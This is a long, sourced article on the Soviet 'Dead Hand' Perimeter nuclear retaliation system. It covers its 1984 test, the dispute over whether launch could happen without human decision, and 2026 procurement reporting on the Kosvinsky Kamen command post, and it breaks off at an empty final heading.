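# Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand": automation in Russian nuclear command

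## How Perimeter was built to work, and the test of November 1984

Perimeter is a Soviet system for delivering a nuclear launch order after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut their communications. It relies on a few rockets that carry radio transmitters in place of warheads. After an attack, they fly over the country and broadcast the order to the surviving missiles. The Soviet armed forces put the system on combat duty, meaning routine operational service, in January 1985. It is part of Soviet, and now Russian, nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons.

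Most people who have heard of Perimeter know it as the Dead Hand, but the name is used in more than one way. Pavel Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, uses it for the whole Soviet approach to retaliating without the leadership, in which Perimeter is one of many channels for carrying the order. Journalists usually mean Perimeter itself. They often picture it as a machine that would retaliate with no human involved, which most specialists dispute.

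Much of what the public knows about the system comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces (the service that operates Russia's land-based missiles), who took on the job in 1984 of making a troubled Perimeter work. In the early 1990s he cautiously passed details to Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer then at the Brookings Institution, as the journalist David Hoffman recalled in a tribute to Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012). Yarynich later talked to Hoffman too, and to Nicholas Thompson of *Wired*. Where these three American writers agree, they may partly be repeating Yarynich's account, but Blair also interviewed other Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details for him. Podvig relies on a different insider, Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission from the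 1960s.

### A few minutes to decide

A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill a country's leaders, or cut their communications, before they can order retaliation. Soviet leaders had feared one since Leonid Brezhnev's day, according to David E. Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*. In remarks that appear on Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman said a leader would have had six or ten minutes to act. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. He says Soviet planners assumed this figure after the United States installed accurate Pershing II missiles in Germany in December 1983. The Pershings may have sharpened the fear, but they cannot have been the origin of the system, because Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, dates the scheme to the 1970s.

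A state that expects such an attack must decide when to fire back. Launch on warning means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. Retaliation after ride-out means launching only after the enemy's warheads have exploded. Soviet planners also recognised a case in between, launch under attack, which means launching after the first warheads have landed but while others are still on their way. Podvig explained these distinctions in 2019 on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He drew on handwritten notes in which Khromov had corrected the American-influenced terms in a copy of Podvig's book. By Khromov's account, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. It adopted ride-out as its main posture around 1970, after a fierce internal dispute, and added launch under attack only in the early 1980s, at great expense, by hardening new missiles to fly through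 the effects of nearby nuclear explosions.

Ride-out gave leaders more time to decide, which Soviet sensors could not do. Podvig points out that the Soviet Union lacked the American ability to confirm an attack with two different kinds of sensor, so its designers could not assume that a leader would decide before the first impact. But a country that waits for the explosions needs somebody to survive them with a working line to the missiles, and a decapitation strike is meant to prevent that.

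### From warning to launch

The sequence starts when early-warning radars or satellites report an attack. The leadership can then issue what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which enables a later launch order but does not itself launch anything. Hoffman calls the corresponding step the "permission sanction", and Blair describes a "fail deadly" message that seems to serve the same purpose. Blair says such a message contains part of the unlock codes that the general staff, the highest military body, holds back so that lower ranks cannot launch on their own. Replying to a reader of his 2019 post, Podvig wrote that he knew of no way to bypass this step, even for the General Secretary, who did not have sole authority anyway.

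It is less clear when the leadership would take this step. In Podvig's account, the command normally follows the detection of an attack. In Thompson's, a high official switches the system on in a crisis, which could be hours or days earlier.

The duty officers come next in the chain. In a passage from Hoffman's book, which appears in The National Interest's *Meet "Dead Hand"* (2019), they rush to hardened concrete globes deep underground, called *shariki*, or little balls. Hoffman puts three or four officers in a globe outside Moscow. Blair writes of a small team at a radio station, and thought in 1993 that the site was probably a bunker at Chekhov, 40 miles south of the capital. Thompson imagines that the people on duty could be anyone from a minister sent in for the crisis to a 25-year-old fresh from the military academy.

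These officers may send the launch order if three things are true: the leadership has enabled the system, nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet soil, and the officers have lost contact with the leadership. Seismic instruments supply some of the evidence of explosions. Thompson also mentions radiation and air-pressure sensors.

Those are Hoffman's three conditions. Thompson's 2009 article has four because it includes the human decision, which Hoffman treats as what follows once his three are met. Thompson writes the procedure as a chain of if/then statements. If someone has switched the system on, it looks for signs of a nuclear hit. If it finds them, it checks for a live link to the general staff. If the link is dead, it passes launch authority to whoever is in the bunker. If that person decides to act, the launch goes ahead. Thompson does not number these steps, and some readers have divided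 them differently. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) also has four steps, but it counts the attempt to reach the leaders separately from its failure.

Thompson adds that the system switches itself off if the link to the general staff still works and between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack. The assumption is that people able to order a counterattack are still alive.

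If the officers instead go ahead, in Blair's description, the equipment assembles a launch order with unlock codes and sends it through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away, in silos or on mobile launchers. A command rocket records its instructions, fires itself, and flies for about 30 minutes on a path that crosses the missile fields, transmitting as it goes. The missiles that have survived in their silos then launch without any action by their crews. Blair says the same of truck-mounted missiles. Podvig says that later versions of Perimeter could reach mobile regiments, submarines and bombers, but he describes crewless launching only for the silos.

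### The test of 13 November 1984

On the day of the test, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing remarkable in them. Blair explained the test nine years later. The general staff activated the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad, which sent the "fail deadly" message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test range near the lower Volga. The rocket flew to within radio range of Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union kept some of its SS-18s (the Western name for a heavy intercontinental missile kept in a silo). From space, the rocket relayed the order to one of these missiles, which launched and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast.

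Blair identifies the command rocket as an SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. Military Review's anonymous article *System "Perimeter"* says instead that the test used the 15A11, a command rocket derived from the SS-17, a silo-based intercontinental missile. The National Interest also describes Perimeter's rockets as modified SS-17s, though without reference to this test.

The launch site supports Blair's account. Anatoly Zak's *MR-UR-100 missile* lists the sites from which the Soviet Union test-launched the SS-17, including its Perimeter variant. All of them are at Tyuratam, the range in Kazakhstan better known as Baikonur, and none at Kapustin Yar, the site Blair names. The National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), the American agency that analysed satellite pictures, reported every quarter on Soviet mobile missiles. Its *Soviet Mobile Missile Activity 1 October--31 December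 1984 Summary Report 26* (1985) records three launches from Kapustin Yar in that quarter of a rocket the analysts labelled KY-14, which they judged to be a standard SS-20 booster carrying a communications payload instead of a weapon. Two were launched three minutes apart and the other alone, which would fit Blair's account. Censors removed the exact dates before releasing the report, so it cannot prove that a KY-14 flew on 13 November, but it does show that the Soviet Union was launching rockets of the kind Blair describes from Kapustin Yar within weeks of that date.

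The two versions were probably confused because both kinds of rocket existed. Blair himself places the operational command rockets of 1993 in SS-17 silos and on SS-25 mobile launchers. Military Review mentions unconfirmed reports of an SS-20-based command rocket called "Horn". A writer who knew that Perimeter's standard rocket came from the SS-17 could easily have assumed that the test used one. On present evidence, the test more likely used an SS-20.

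Blair describes the exercise as a test of the radio chain, from the war room to a missile leaving its silo. He mentions no simulated explosions or deliberately severed line, so the test is poor evidence of how well the sensors worked or what duty officers would have done with their readings. The system went into service two months later, in January 1985, according to Military Review; Hoffman and Thompson give only the year.

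### Revenge as a reason to wait

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, both told Thompson that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain Moscow rather than to threaten Washington. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A leader who fears dying before he can respond has a strong motive to launch on the first alarm. If he knows that retaliation will follow whether or not he lives, he has less reason to rush and can wait to see whether the alarm is real.

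Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. A leader has ten minutes to respond to a warning that he thinks has a one-in-ten chance of being real. Without Perimeter, if he launches at once, there is a nine-in-ten chance that he starts a nuclear war over a radar fault. If he waits, there is a one-in-ten chance that the warheads land and he dies before ordering a response. If he fears an unanswered attack enough, he launches. With a Perimeter that would work four times in five, counting both the machinery and the officers' willingness to act, he can issue the preliminary command and wait. If the warning is false, nothing explodes and he cancels the command. If it is real, the officers can still send the launch order, so the chance of an unanswered attack falls from 10 per cent to 2. He now has much less to gain by launching early, while the risk of starting a war by mistake is unchanged.

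The example makes Perimeter look somewhat better than it was. A leader who waits can fire only the missiles that survive the attack. The Soviet Union also had other protected channels and reserve command posts, so a leader without Perimeter would not have been quite so helpless.

Thompson's evidence that the designers meant Perimeter to keep Soviet leaders from launching too early is the word of two men, speaking some 24 years after the system entered service, one of whom had helped build it and was proud of it. Khromov's notes give the claim some independent support, because he described the whole command system as following the same logic. The preliminary command, for example, let leaders respond to a warning without doing anything irreversible. Podvig concludes that the false alarm of 1983, when the duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be mistaken,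 was less dangerous than people usually believe, since nobody would have launched on an alert alone. But if Khromov was right that Moscow never relied on launch on warning, Perimeter still helped, though less than Thompson suggests, by making it easier for frightened leaders to keep to an existing policy of waiting.

Part of the danger only moves to the moment of activation. A command that launches nothing is easier to give than one that does, and a nervous leadership might give it early or by mistake. Podvig cites a case from Yarynich's book in which the Rocket Forces' command centre issued a preliminary command in error. One missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the mistake. Podvig is much more concerned about automation in assessing early-warning data and deciding to issue the preliminary command than in the final launch step.

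The rest of the risk comes from the sensors. Thompson is right that a nuclear explosion on one's own territory is far easier to confirm than a distant launch, and a false alarm would need both a false detection and a broken communications line. But a single warhead on Moscow, fired by accident or by a third country, could both set off the sensors and break the line. Podvig believes the system could probably withstand an accidental launch of a few missiles without retaliating. That seems plausible as long as the missiles miss the people who would have to call off the retaliation. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch could not be known, but was sure it rose in a crisis, when the leadership would have the system enabled.

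When Thompson pressed him on what would happen if everything failed together, Yarynich pointed to the officers in the bunker. He stressed that they *can* launch, but that nothing compels them to. Thompson asked whether he would have launched himself, and Yarynich could not say.

### Why keep it secret?

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, much as it does the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, the title character points out that secrecy defeats the machine's purpose. Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration knew of Perimeter. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of those years, had never heard of it. Nor had Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led the Soviet side in arms negotiations at the time.

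In a 2009 American public radio interview, available from KPBS, Thompson gave three reasons for the secrecy. The Soviet military was secretive by habit, even towards its own diplomats. An adversary who knew about the system might find a way to disable or trick it. And only Soviet leaders needed to know about a system meant to calm them. Thompson gives the last reason the most weight. It explains why secrecy did not make Perimeter useless, but not why Moscow would turn down the extra deterrence it could have gained by simply announcing the system. Fear of sabotage explains that better, perhaps together with habit. Yarynich, whose testimony largely supports the self-restraint argument, was not persuaded by any of these reasons. He told Hoffman that keeping the system secret was "utter stupidity", because a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows that it exists.

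### American counterparts

The United States faced the same problem and built some of the same hardware. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System used command rockets much like Perimeter's. The country also had seismic and radiation sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world. According to Thompson, it never joined these into one system for fear of accidents. Instead, from 1961 to 1990 it kept an airborne command post, known as Looking Glass, in flight around the clock, and made sure Moscow knew. The crew could order the missiles to launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed.

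Blair wrote that the United States had its own version of the doomsday machine, with less gadgetry and more people entitled to give the order. He was referring to predelegation, the practice of giving subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order retaliation if they had lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, and Blair presumed in 1993 that they still could. Those two conditions match the second and third items on the checklist in the Soviet bunker. The American arrangement had no equivalent of the first item, the preliminary command by which Soviet leaders handed over authority to retaliate when an attack seemed to be coming. American commanders held that authority all along.

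## Whether the Soviet system could launch without a human decision

In every recorded version of the Soviet scheme, people had to switch the system on before it could act. Accounts differ on what happened next. An automated system gathers and checks the signals but leaves the final step to a person, while an automatic one issues the launch order itself once set conditions are met. Perimeter with officers in a bunker is automated in this sense. Yet two well-placed Soviet officials told an American interviewer that an automatic trigger was in service, and in 1985 a third was still asking for one.

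### The Belyakov memorandum

The best document on the question is an internal Central Committee paper from 1985, which Podvig posted in 2006 on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Its author, Oleg Belyakov, headed the department that oversaw the defence industry. While discussing how to make Soviet strategic forces more effective, he complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". The top command would activate it in a crisis, and Moscow would notify the adversary. By "fully automated" he evidently meant that the system, once activated, would launch without a further human decision.

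Aleksei Kalashnikov, who chaired the Rocket Forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The Rocket Forces' research institute put the figure at 10 per cent, according to Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, told Hines that a tenth of the arsenal would do unacceptable damage, so on Kalashnikov's figure retaliation would have fallen far short of that level. A system that needed no surviving commander would have solved part of this problem, which helps explain its appeal. Disclosing the system would presumably also have discouraged a decapitation strike, as Podvig (2025) points out in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, but Perimeter could not do that while it was secret.

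Belyakov, the head of the defence industry department, wrote his paper in 1985, the year Perimeter entered service. He would hardly have complained that people were neglecting the idea of an automatic system if Perimeter had already been running in automatic mode. His paper is therefore strong evidence that such a system had serious backing in 1985 and that the leadership had not adopted it.

The 1985 complaint cannot show what the General Staff did in the six years before the Soviet Union collapsed. It also does not rule out that engineers had already designed, or even built, an automatic trigger that nobody had permission to use. Podvig goes further than this document allows when he writes that Soviet documents show the command system "has never operated in this mode". The only source he cites for that passage is his own 2006 post about Belyakov.

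### Blair's claim and Yarynich's reply

In his October 1993 article in the New York Times, Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest was "totally automated". In his account, the team had nothing to decide. The next day The Independent reported that the machine could trigger a counterstrike after an attack had wiped out Russia's "human leadership". This is true of Perimeter on every account, since the system is meant to work without the leadership, but readers could easily conclude that it needs no people at all.

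Much of the automation that Blair describes, such as the command rockets and the crewless silos, operates after the decision to retaliate. When a reader of the 2006 post quoted a later article by Blair, Podvig objected that it "mixes different aspects of the problem", because crewless launching has little or nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. That is also a fair criticism of most of the 1993 article, but not of the "mechanical procedures", which took place in the bunker before any rocket flew. The designers and operators whom Blair interviewed may have described a checklist, and he may have assumed that it left the officers no choice.

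Yarynich replied in the same newspaper, in "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch", that people kept the final decision. At least one bibliography dates this piece 1 February 1993, eight months before the article it answers, but the correct year is 1994.

Few people were better placed to know than Yarynich. In November 1983, before he began working on Perimeter, he spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel in the Urals, testing whether a radio signal could get out of a mountain where the Rocket Forces were building a command post, Hoffman recalled in West Hawaii Today. But Yarynich was proud of the system, which gave him a reason to stress its safeguards. One remark he made to Thompson in 2009, which opens History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, could be read as support for Blair: "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." But he also told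 Thompson that nothing compelled the officers in the bunker to launch, so he more likely meant that the responsibility passed down to them.

### What Soviet officials told a Pentagon contractor

Around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, the contractor BDM sent John Hines, a former American army officer and Soviet specialist, to interview Soviet officials about nuclear strategy. The interviews led to *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a two-volume study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995). The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, put the study online with a commentary by Burr and Savranskaya (2009), *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Four of the officials discussed the Dead Hand, their or Hines's name for an automatic trigger for the command rockets. Two said it was in service, and two said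 Moscow had dropped it.

General Varfolomei Korobushin brought it up first, in December 1992. He had been deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces for ten years, in charge of control systems. Hines had asked him about Presidential Directive 59, an American policy statement of the Carter years that suggested early strikes on Soviet leaders and command posts. Korobushin retorted that such a plan would have been futile. A combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would set off several command rockets, and these would launch every remaining missile, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger it. Korobushin said that the system was not on, and that its operators would activate it only in a crisis. (His list of sensors suggests a better answer, since an earthquake gives off neither a flash nor radiation.)

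The fullest description came in June 1993 from Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the head of the Central Committee's defence industry department on strategic arms. By his account there were two ways to launch a command rocket. The leadership could order it directly if too little time remained for the normal launch procedures. Or a decision-maker at the centre could "unblock" the system, which handed control to automatic triggers at the rockets. Each trigger drew on sensors for light, seismic shock, radiation and air density, and Kataev described no one in a bunker who would weigh the evidence before launch. He said that whoever unblocked the system would expect every decision-maker to be dead by the time the rockets flew.

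Viktor Surikov contradicted them both that September. He had been deputy director of the main research institute of the Soviet missile industry, and he said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, with its seismic, light and radiation sensors. His director and Oleg Baklanov, the party official responsible for military industry, approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it, on Korobushin's advice according to Surikov, and the trigger "was never realized".

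Danilevich had already told Hines much the same, though less clearly. At first he described a rocket that went up after a massive hit and signalled for "the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons". Hines said that somebody had to push a button to launch the American equivalent. Danilevich agreed, and added that the signal then went out automatically. Hines pressed him about a system that would guarantee retaliation even if the leaders were dead. Danilevich said that both countries had had such ideas, and that they were dangerous because "automation is automation". He said Moscow had rejected this one for fear of an accidental war.

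Burr and Savranskaya write that "several" interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed. In the interviews they cite, two people said this, Korobushin and Kataev, and their accounts are not independent. Hines and his colleagues had tried to question people separately so that they would not influence one another, but Hines interviewed Korobushin in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in.

Kataev knew about weapons programmes, but he told Hines that his department had no control over what the army did with its weapons. His dates are also doubtful. In the thesis, Hines cites him and other sources for the claim that an automatic system was operational by the late 1970s. But in the interview, Hines asked only whether the missiles were operational by 1981, and Kataev answered that they definitely were by the early 1980s. Perimeter did not go on combat duty until January 1985, and that same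 year Belyakov, who headed Kataev's department, was complaining that nobody would take up the automatic system.

Korobushin's account is harder to dismiss. Hines asked another general, Iurii Kirshin, whether Korobushin or Danilevich would know more about nuclear doctrine. Kirshin chose Danilevich but called Korobushin technically very knowledgeable, which matters because whether a trigger existed is a technical question. Danilevich was better placed to know whether the General Staff accepted it, because he was Akhromeev's assistant for doctrine and strategy from 1984. According to Hines and colleagues, Akhromeev must have made the decision after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

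The two men who described a rejection are more believable. Surikov had good reason to boast about his invention, yet he said that it was rejected. His story also fits Belyakov's memorandum. If Akhromeev turned the design down within a year or so of his promotion, Belyakov's complaint looks like the defence industry's protest against that decision. Hines noted that Korobushin had spoken "somewhat spontaneously and with anger". Korobushin may have been describing a working system and left out its duty officers to make his point, or he may have wanted an American to believe that killing Soviet leaders would achieve nothing. If the latter, he was giving the adversary the notification that Belyakov had wanted seven years earlier, though he himself had advised against the system.

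Hines was more cautious, calling the evidence mixed. He concluded that the automatic trigger probably reached the design stage and possibly the prototype stage, but that it was unclear whether it was ever fully deployed and activated. Burr and Savranskaya list two specialists who continued to believe it had entered service: Steven Zaloga, in a 2002 book, and Blair, in a 2003 article.

### The designs that Moscow gave up

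Hoffman reconciles the accounts by putting them in sequence. Soviet planners first drew up plans for a fully automatic system, then reconsidered and built a semi-automatic one that left the decision to the duty officers. This would explain why so many knowledgeable people remembered an automatic Dead Hand.

There seem to have been at least two designs. Surikov's trigger responded to signs of nuclear explosions. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book edited by Podvig, describes a different design, in which the supreme commander could activate Perimeter on the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a set period, the command rockets would take off and transmit the launch order. This allowed a leader who had reacted to a false alarm to cancel the launch, while ensuring retaliation if the leader was killed.

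The weakness is that the system responds the same way to a broken communication line as to a dead leader. If the alarm is false and the leader sends the order to stop, a relay could fail or somebody at the command post could mishandle the message. The rockets would then launch anyway, and the missiles would follow, though no warhead had landed on Soviet soil. According to the chapter, Moscow gave up the design for this reason, and the decision to deploy Perimeter took into account the chance that nobody would be able to stop the sequence. In the system that Thompson describes, the passage of time is instead a reason to switch off.

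The chapter's evidence for the timer is not independent of Yarynich, because the chapter relies on a handful of publications, chiefly by Yarynich, Blair and Zaloga. According to one of its endnotes, there is "almost no information" about Russian command and control. But the timer explains why engineers would have worried about being unable to stop the machine, which the sensor design does not.

### Has Podvig changed his mind?

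In 2006 Podvig told a reader of his blog that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". Twenty years later Viktor Khalin, a retired general, wrote that a modernised command post in the Urals could work automatically. Podvig replied that this was "not an entirely new capability", because it had existed in the 1980s.

The two statements are mostly about different things. By Perimeter, Podvig means a communications channel, which only carries orders. He describes it in The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) in the same terms as in 2006. The capability that he now acknowledges belongs to the wider command system. Once the conditions for a launch are met at a reserve command post, a circuit could in principle send the order as well as an officer could. His use of "Dead Hand" has changed. In 2006 it meant the automatic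 machine that the Soviet Union never built, but in 2026 it means the whole arrangement for retaliating without the leadership, which Russia never switched off.

That does not fully reconcile Podvig's accounts. He first described a machine that the Soviet Union never built, and later a mode that it had available but did not use, and he does not explain the change. He now reads Belyakov's proposal as a change in procedure, in which leaders would presumably issue the preliminary command when a crisis began, without waiting to detect an attack, and would tell the other side. Yet in Podvig's own translation Belyakov wanted to "create" a system, which is an odd word if the equipment already existed. Podvig's 2025 statement that it is unknown how much autonomy the operators of a reserve post would have had is better supported.

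### The sources compared

| Source | Claim | Basis | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belyakov, 1985 | Officials were neglecting a proposal for an automatic system | His own position at the head of the department | High for 1985; no help for later years |
| Korobushin, 1992 | An automatic trigger was in service, to be activated in a crisis | Ten years in charge of Rocket Forces control systems | Low to moderate: expert, but angry, and Surikov contradicts him |
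| Danilevich, 1992 | Moscow considered an automatic system and rejected it | General Staff service, 1964 to 1990 | Fairly high, though his wording wavers |
| Kataev, 1993 | Sensors at each command rocket could launch it | Staff work on weapons programmes | Moderate on the design, low on deployment |
| Surikov, 1993 | He designed the trigger and Akhromeev rejected it | First-hand | Fairly high; he admits a failure |
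| Blair, 1993 | A small team, with everything else automated | Interviews with designers and operators | Good on transmission and launch, weak on the officers' discretion |
| Yarynich, 1994 | People kept the final decision | Work on Perimeter from 1984 | High on the system as built, allowing for his pride in it |
| *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, 2001 | Moscow abandoned a design with a timer | A few publications, some by Blair and Yarynich | Moderate; plausible but thinly sourced |
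| Podvig, 2026 | Automatic operation was possible in the 1980s but not used | Belyakov's paper and the logic of the command sequence | Good on the logic; "not used" is firm only up to 1985 |

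## Whether Perimeter still exists: Russian statements and the Kosvinsky Kamen command post

Belyakov's complaint about automatic retaliation dates from 1985, and the officials who talked to Hines were describing the Soviet Union in its last years, so neither source shows whether Russia kept Perimeter afterwards. For a long time the public evidence was largely a few remarks by Russian generals. In September 2026 three news organisations added building records for a command post inside a mountain in the Urals, which started an argument over whether Russia had brought the system back or had never turned it off.

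### What Russian officials have said

Sergei Karakaev, who then commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed. He told Russian media that it was always on duty, according to SB News' *Insurance against apocalypse*, a December 2026 article in a Belarusian state newspaper. No other Russian statement is as strong as evidence, because Karakaev was a serving officer talking about his own force, and he was describing the system rather than threatening anybody with it. But he had an obvious motive to present it as ready.

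In November 2018, the Russian weekly *Zvezda* interviewed Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had been chief of staff of the Rocket Forces in the 1990s (The National Interest wrongly calls him their commander). The United States had just announced that it would leave the treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles. The interviewer asked whether Russia could respond in time if such missiles near its borders cut the warning time to two or three minutes, or whether Russia had broken Perimeter up for parts. Yesin answered that the system "is functioning, it has even been improved", but he did not describe the improvements.

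SB News quotes only that half of Yesin's answer. He went on to say that by the time Perimeter activated, Russia could launch only the few missiles that had survived the first strike. He also said that Russia would consider a doctrine of striking first if the United States deployed the missiles in Europe. Like Kalashnikov in the 1980s, he worried that a launch order would be of limited use once the missiles had been destroyed.

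At a meeting with military and industry leaders in Sochi on 11 November 2020, President Vladimir Putin said officials had told him that an "absolutely secure facility for controlling strategic nuclear forces" was nearly complete. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that he also urged them to keep upgrading the command systems, however modern these already were. Putin named neither the site nor Perimeter. TWZ's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* suggested three possibilities: Kosvinsky Kamen in the northern Urals, Mount Yamantau in the southern Urals, or a site unknown outside Russia. Kosvinsky Kamen is by far the most likely, because the records that came out in 2026 show that purchases for it peaked in 2020 and 2021.

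Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made the best-known but least informative remark while trading insults with Donald Trump. Trump had called the Russian and Indian economies dead and told Medvedev to watch his words. On 31 July 2025 Medvedev replied on Telegram that Trump should remember his favourite films about the walking dead and how dangerous the "Dead Hand", which does not exist in nature, could be. The next day Trump announced on Truth Social that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev meant it. Trump did not say whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered.

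Medvedev was making a threat. He used the Western nickname, literally denied that the system existed, and holds a post with no command over nuclear forces. His message is evidence that the legend has become useful to Russian politicians, but it provides very little information about the equipment.

### The building work at Kosvinsky Kamen

Object 1335, also called "Grot", is a hardened command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen. On 26 September 2026, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch published findings about the site jointly with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group founded by the exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky.

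According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), its reporters spent many months of 2024 collecting more than two million military procurement documents from a public Russian database. The authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, but the reporters got around the restrictions with scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Danwatch and its partners then compared the documents with satellite images and with photographs that soldiers had posted online, and talked to men who had served at the base.

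The files go back to 2011, but large-scale buying for Object 1335 began in 2018. NV's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026) lists the orders up to August 2024: at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement, about 600 kilometres of electrical cable and 182 ventilation units. The Insider puts the steel at about 20,000 tonnes and reports that contractors used 361 kilometres of cable and 160 ventilation units in 2020 alone. If both outlets are counting the same orders, about 60% of the cable and 88% of the ventilation units were installed that year. The records probably end in August 2024 because Danwatch was gathering its documents that year, not because construction stopped.

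The two outlets also disagree about the concrete, though both cite Per Goltermann, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark. NV reports his estimate that the cement would make around 150,000 cubic metres of concrete, while The Insider gives the figure as 150,000 *square* metres of surface. NV must be right, because its figures work out at about 377 kilograms of cement per cubic metre, an ordinary mix for structural concrete.

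Construction records list at least 24 underground chambers connected to a compressed-air system. The main entrance and the emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart in a straight line, and one former soldier said people could travel through the tunnels by bus. Satellite images show heaps of excavated rock and what appear to be six new entrances. The orders included filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination, earthquake-resistant equipment, and, in 2019, about five megawatts of refrigeration. The Dossier Center thinks a command post would need this much cooling to remove the heat from transmitters and computers that run continuously.

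According to one procurement document, the complex was to hold control, communications and security systems, and permanent facilities for personnel on combat duty. Russia therefore designed it to have a crew, even if some of the equipment can operate by itself.

### An old site

The Dossier Center also found a poster with a history of military unit 20003, which operates the facility, and Podvig published a translation. The first proposals for a command post of "absolute" protection date from 1975 to 1980, when a state design bureau began looking for a site. A Military-Industrial Commission decision of 11 February 1981 led to technical proposals for Grot as a backup central command post of the Rocket Forces. Surveyors measured the conductivity of the rock and confirmed that radio signals could pass through it unusually well. A second decision, on 25 January 1982, started construction, which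 according to the poster "continues to the present day". The waterlogged tunnel where Yarynich tested a radio signal in November 1983 was very probably at this site.

The "absolute" protection mentioned on the poster seems to be a technical category in Russian military construction, meaning the post should withstand a direct nuclear strike. The "absolutely secure facility" in Putin's speech sounds like a translation of the same term.

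Perimeter and the Kosvinsky Kamen command post have different origins. The Soviet government assigned Perimeter's development to the Yuzhnoye missile design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk by a decree of 30 August 1974, according to Rodina's *РФ модернизировала советский ядерный контур "Периметр"* (2026). The Russians did not declare Kosvinsky Kamen finished until 1996, TWZ reports. Perimeter had gone on combat duty about eleven years earlier, so the condition of the command post is a poor guide to whether Perimeter is running.

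### From a bunker to Perimeter

The procurement files are good evidence that Russia built a very large command post. The investigators relied on publications by two Russian officers to explain what it does.

*Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports that Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He writes about it openly in *Veteran Missileman*, a military newspaper. According to The Insider, Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way at Object 1335 to place the Perimeter automation system on experimental combat duty. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation. In 2026, Khalin wrote that the site was technically capable of an automatic retaliatory strike.

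Khalin's 2022 article matters most because it names Perimeter and Object 1335 together. Andreyev, as The Insider summarises him, speaks only of the facility. The dates fit well, with heavy buying in 2020 and 2021, Putin's statement in late 2020 that work was "nearing completion", trials in 2022 and the start of duty in 2023. Khalin, like Yarynich, was describing his own work and may well overstate its merits. But he was writing for old colleagues in a veterans' newspaper, so the article was probably not meant as a warning to Washington.

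According to InternetUA's *Глибоко під Уралом ховають "Мертву руку"* (2026), which retells the *Sunday Times* article, the mountain command post, Object 1335, could send long-wave radio signals to mobile launchers carrying command rockets, and the rockets would then broadcast the launch order. Podvig counts the mountain as only one of many reserve command posts (others are in aircraft), and Russia could rebuild it without changing the rockets.

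There is a little news about the command rockets, which is better evidence about Perimeter itself. Khodorkovsky lists two mobile successors to the original silo-based rocket: Gorn ("Horn"), based on the SS-20, and Sirena, based on the SS-25. A newer version, Sirena-M, uses the Yars, a current Russian missile, and was due for delivery by 2025. Khodorkovsky gives no source for the date and does not say whether the rocket arrived. If the order was real, Russia was buying new command rockets, which it would be unlikely to do for a system it had abandoned.

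### Khalin's two modes

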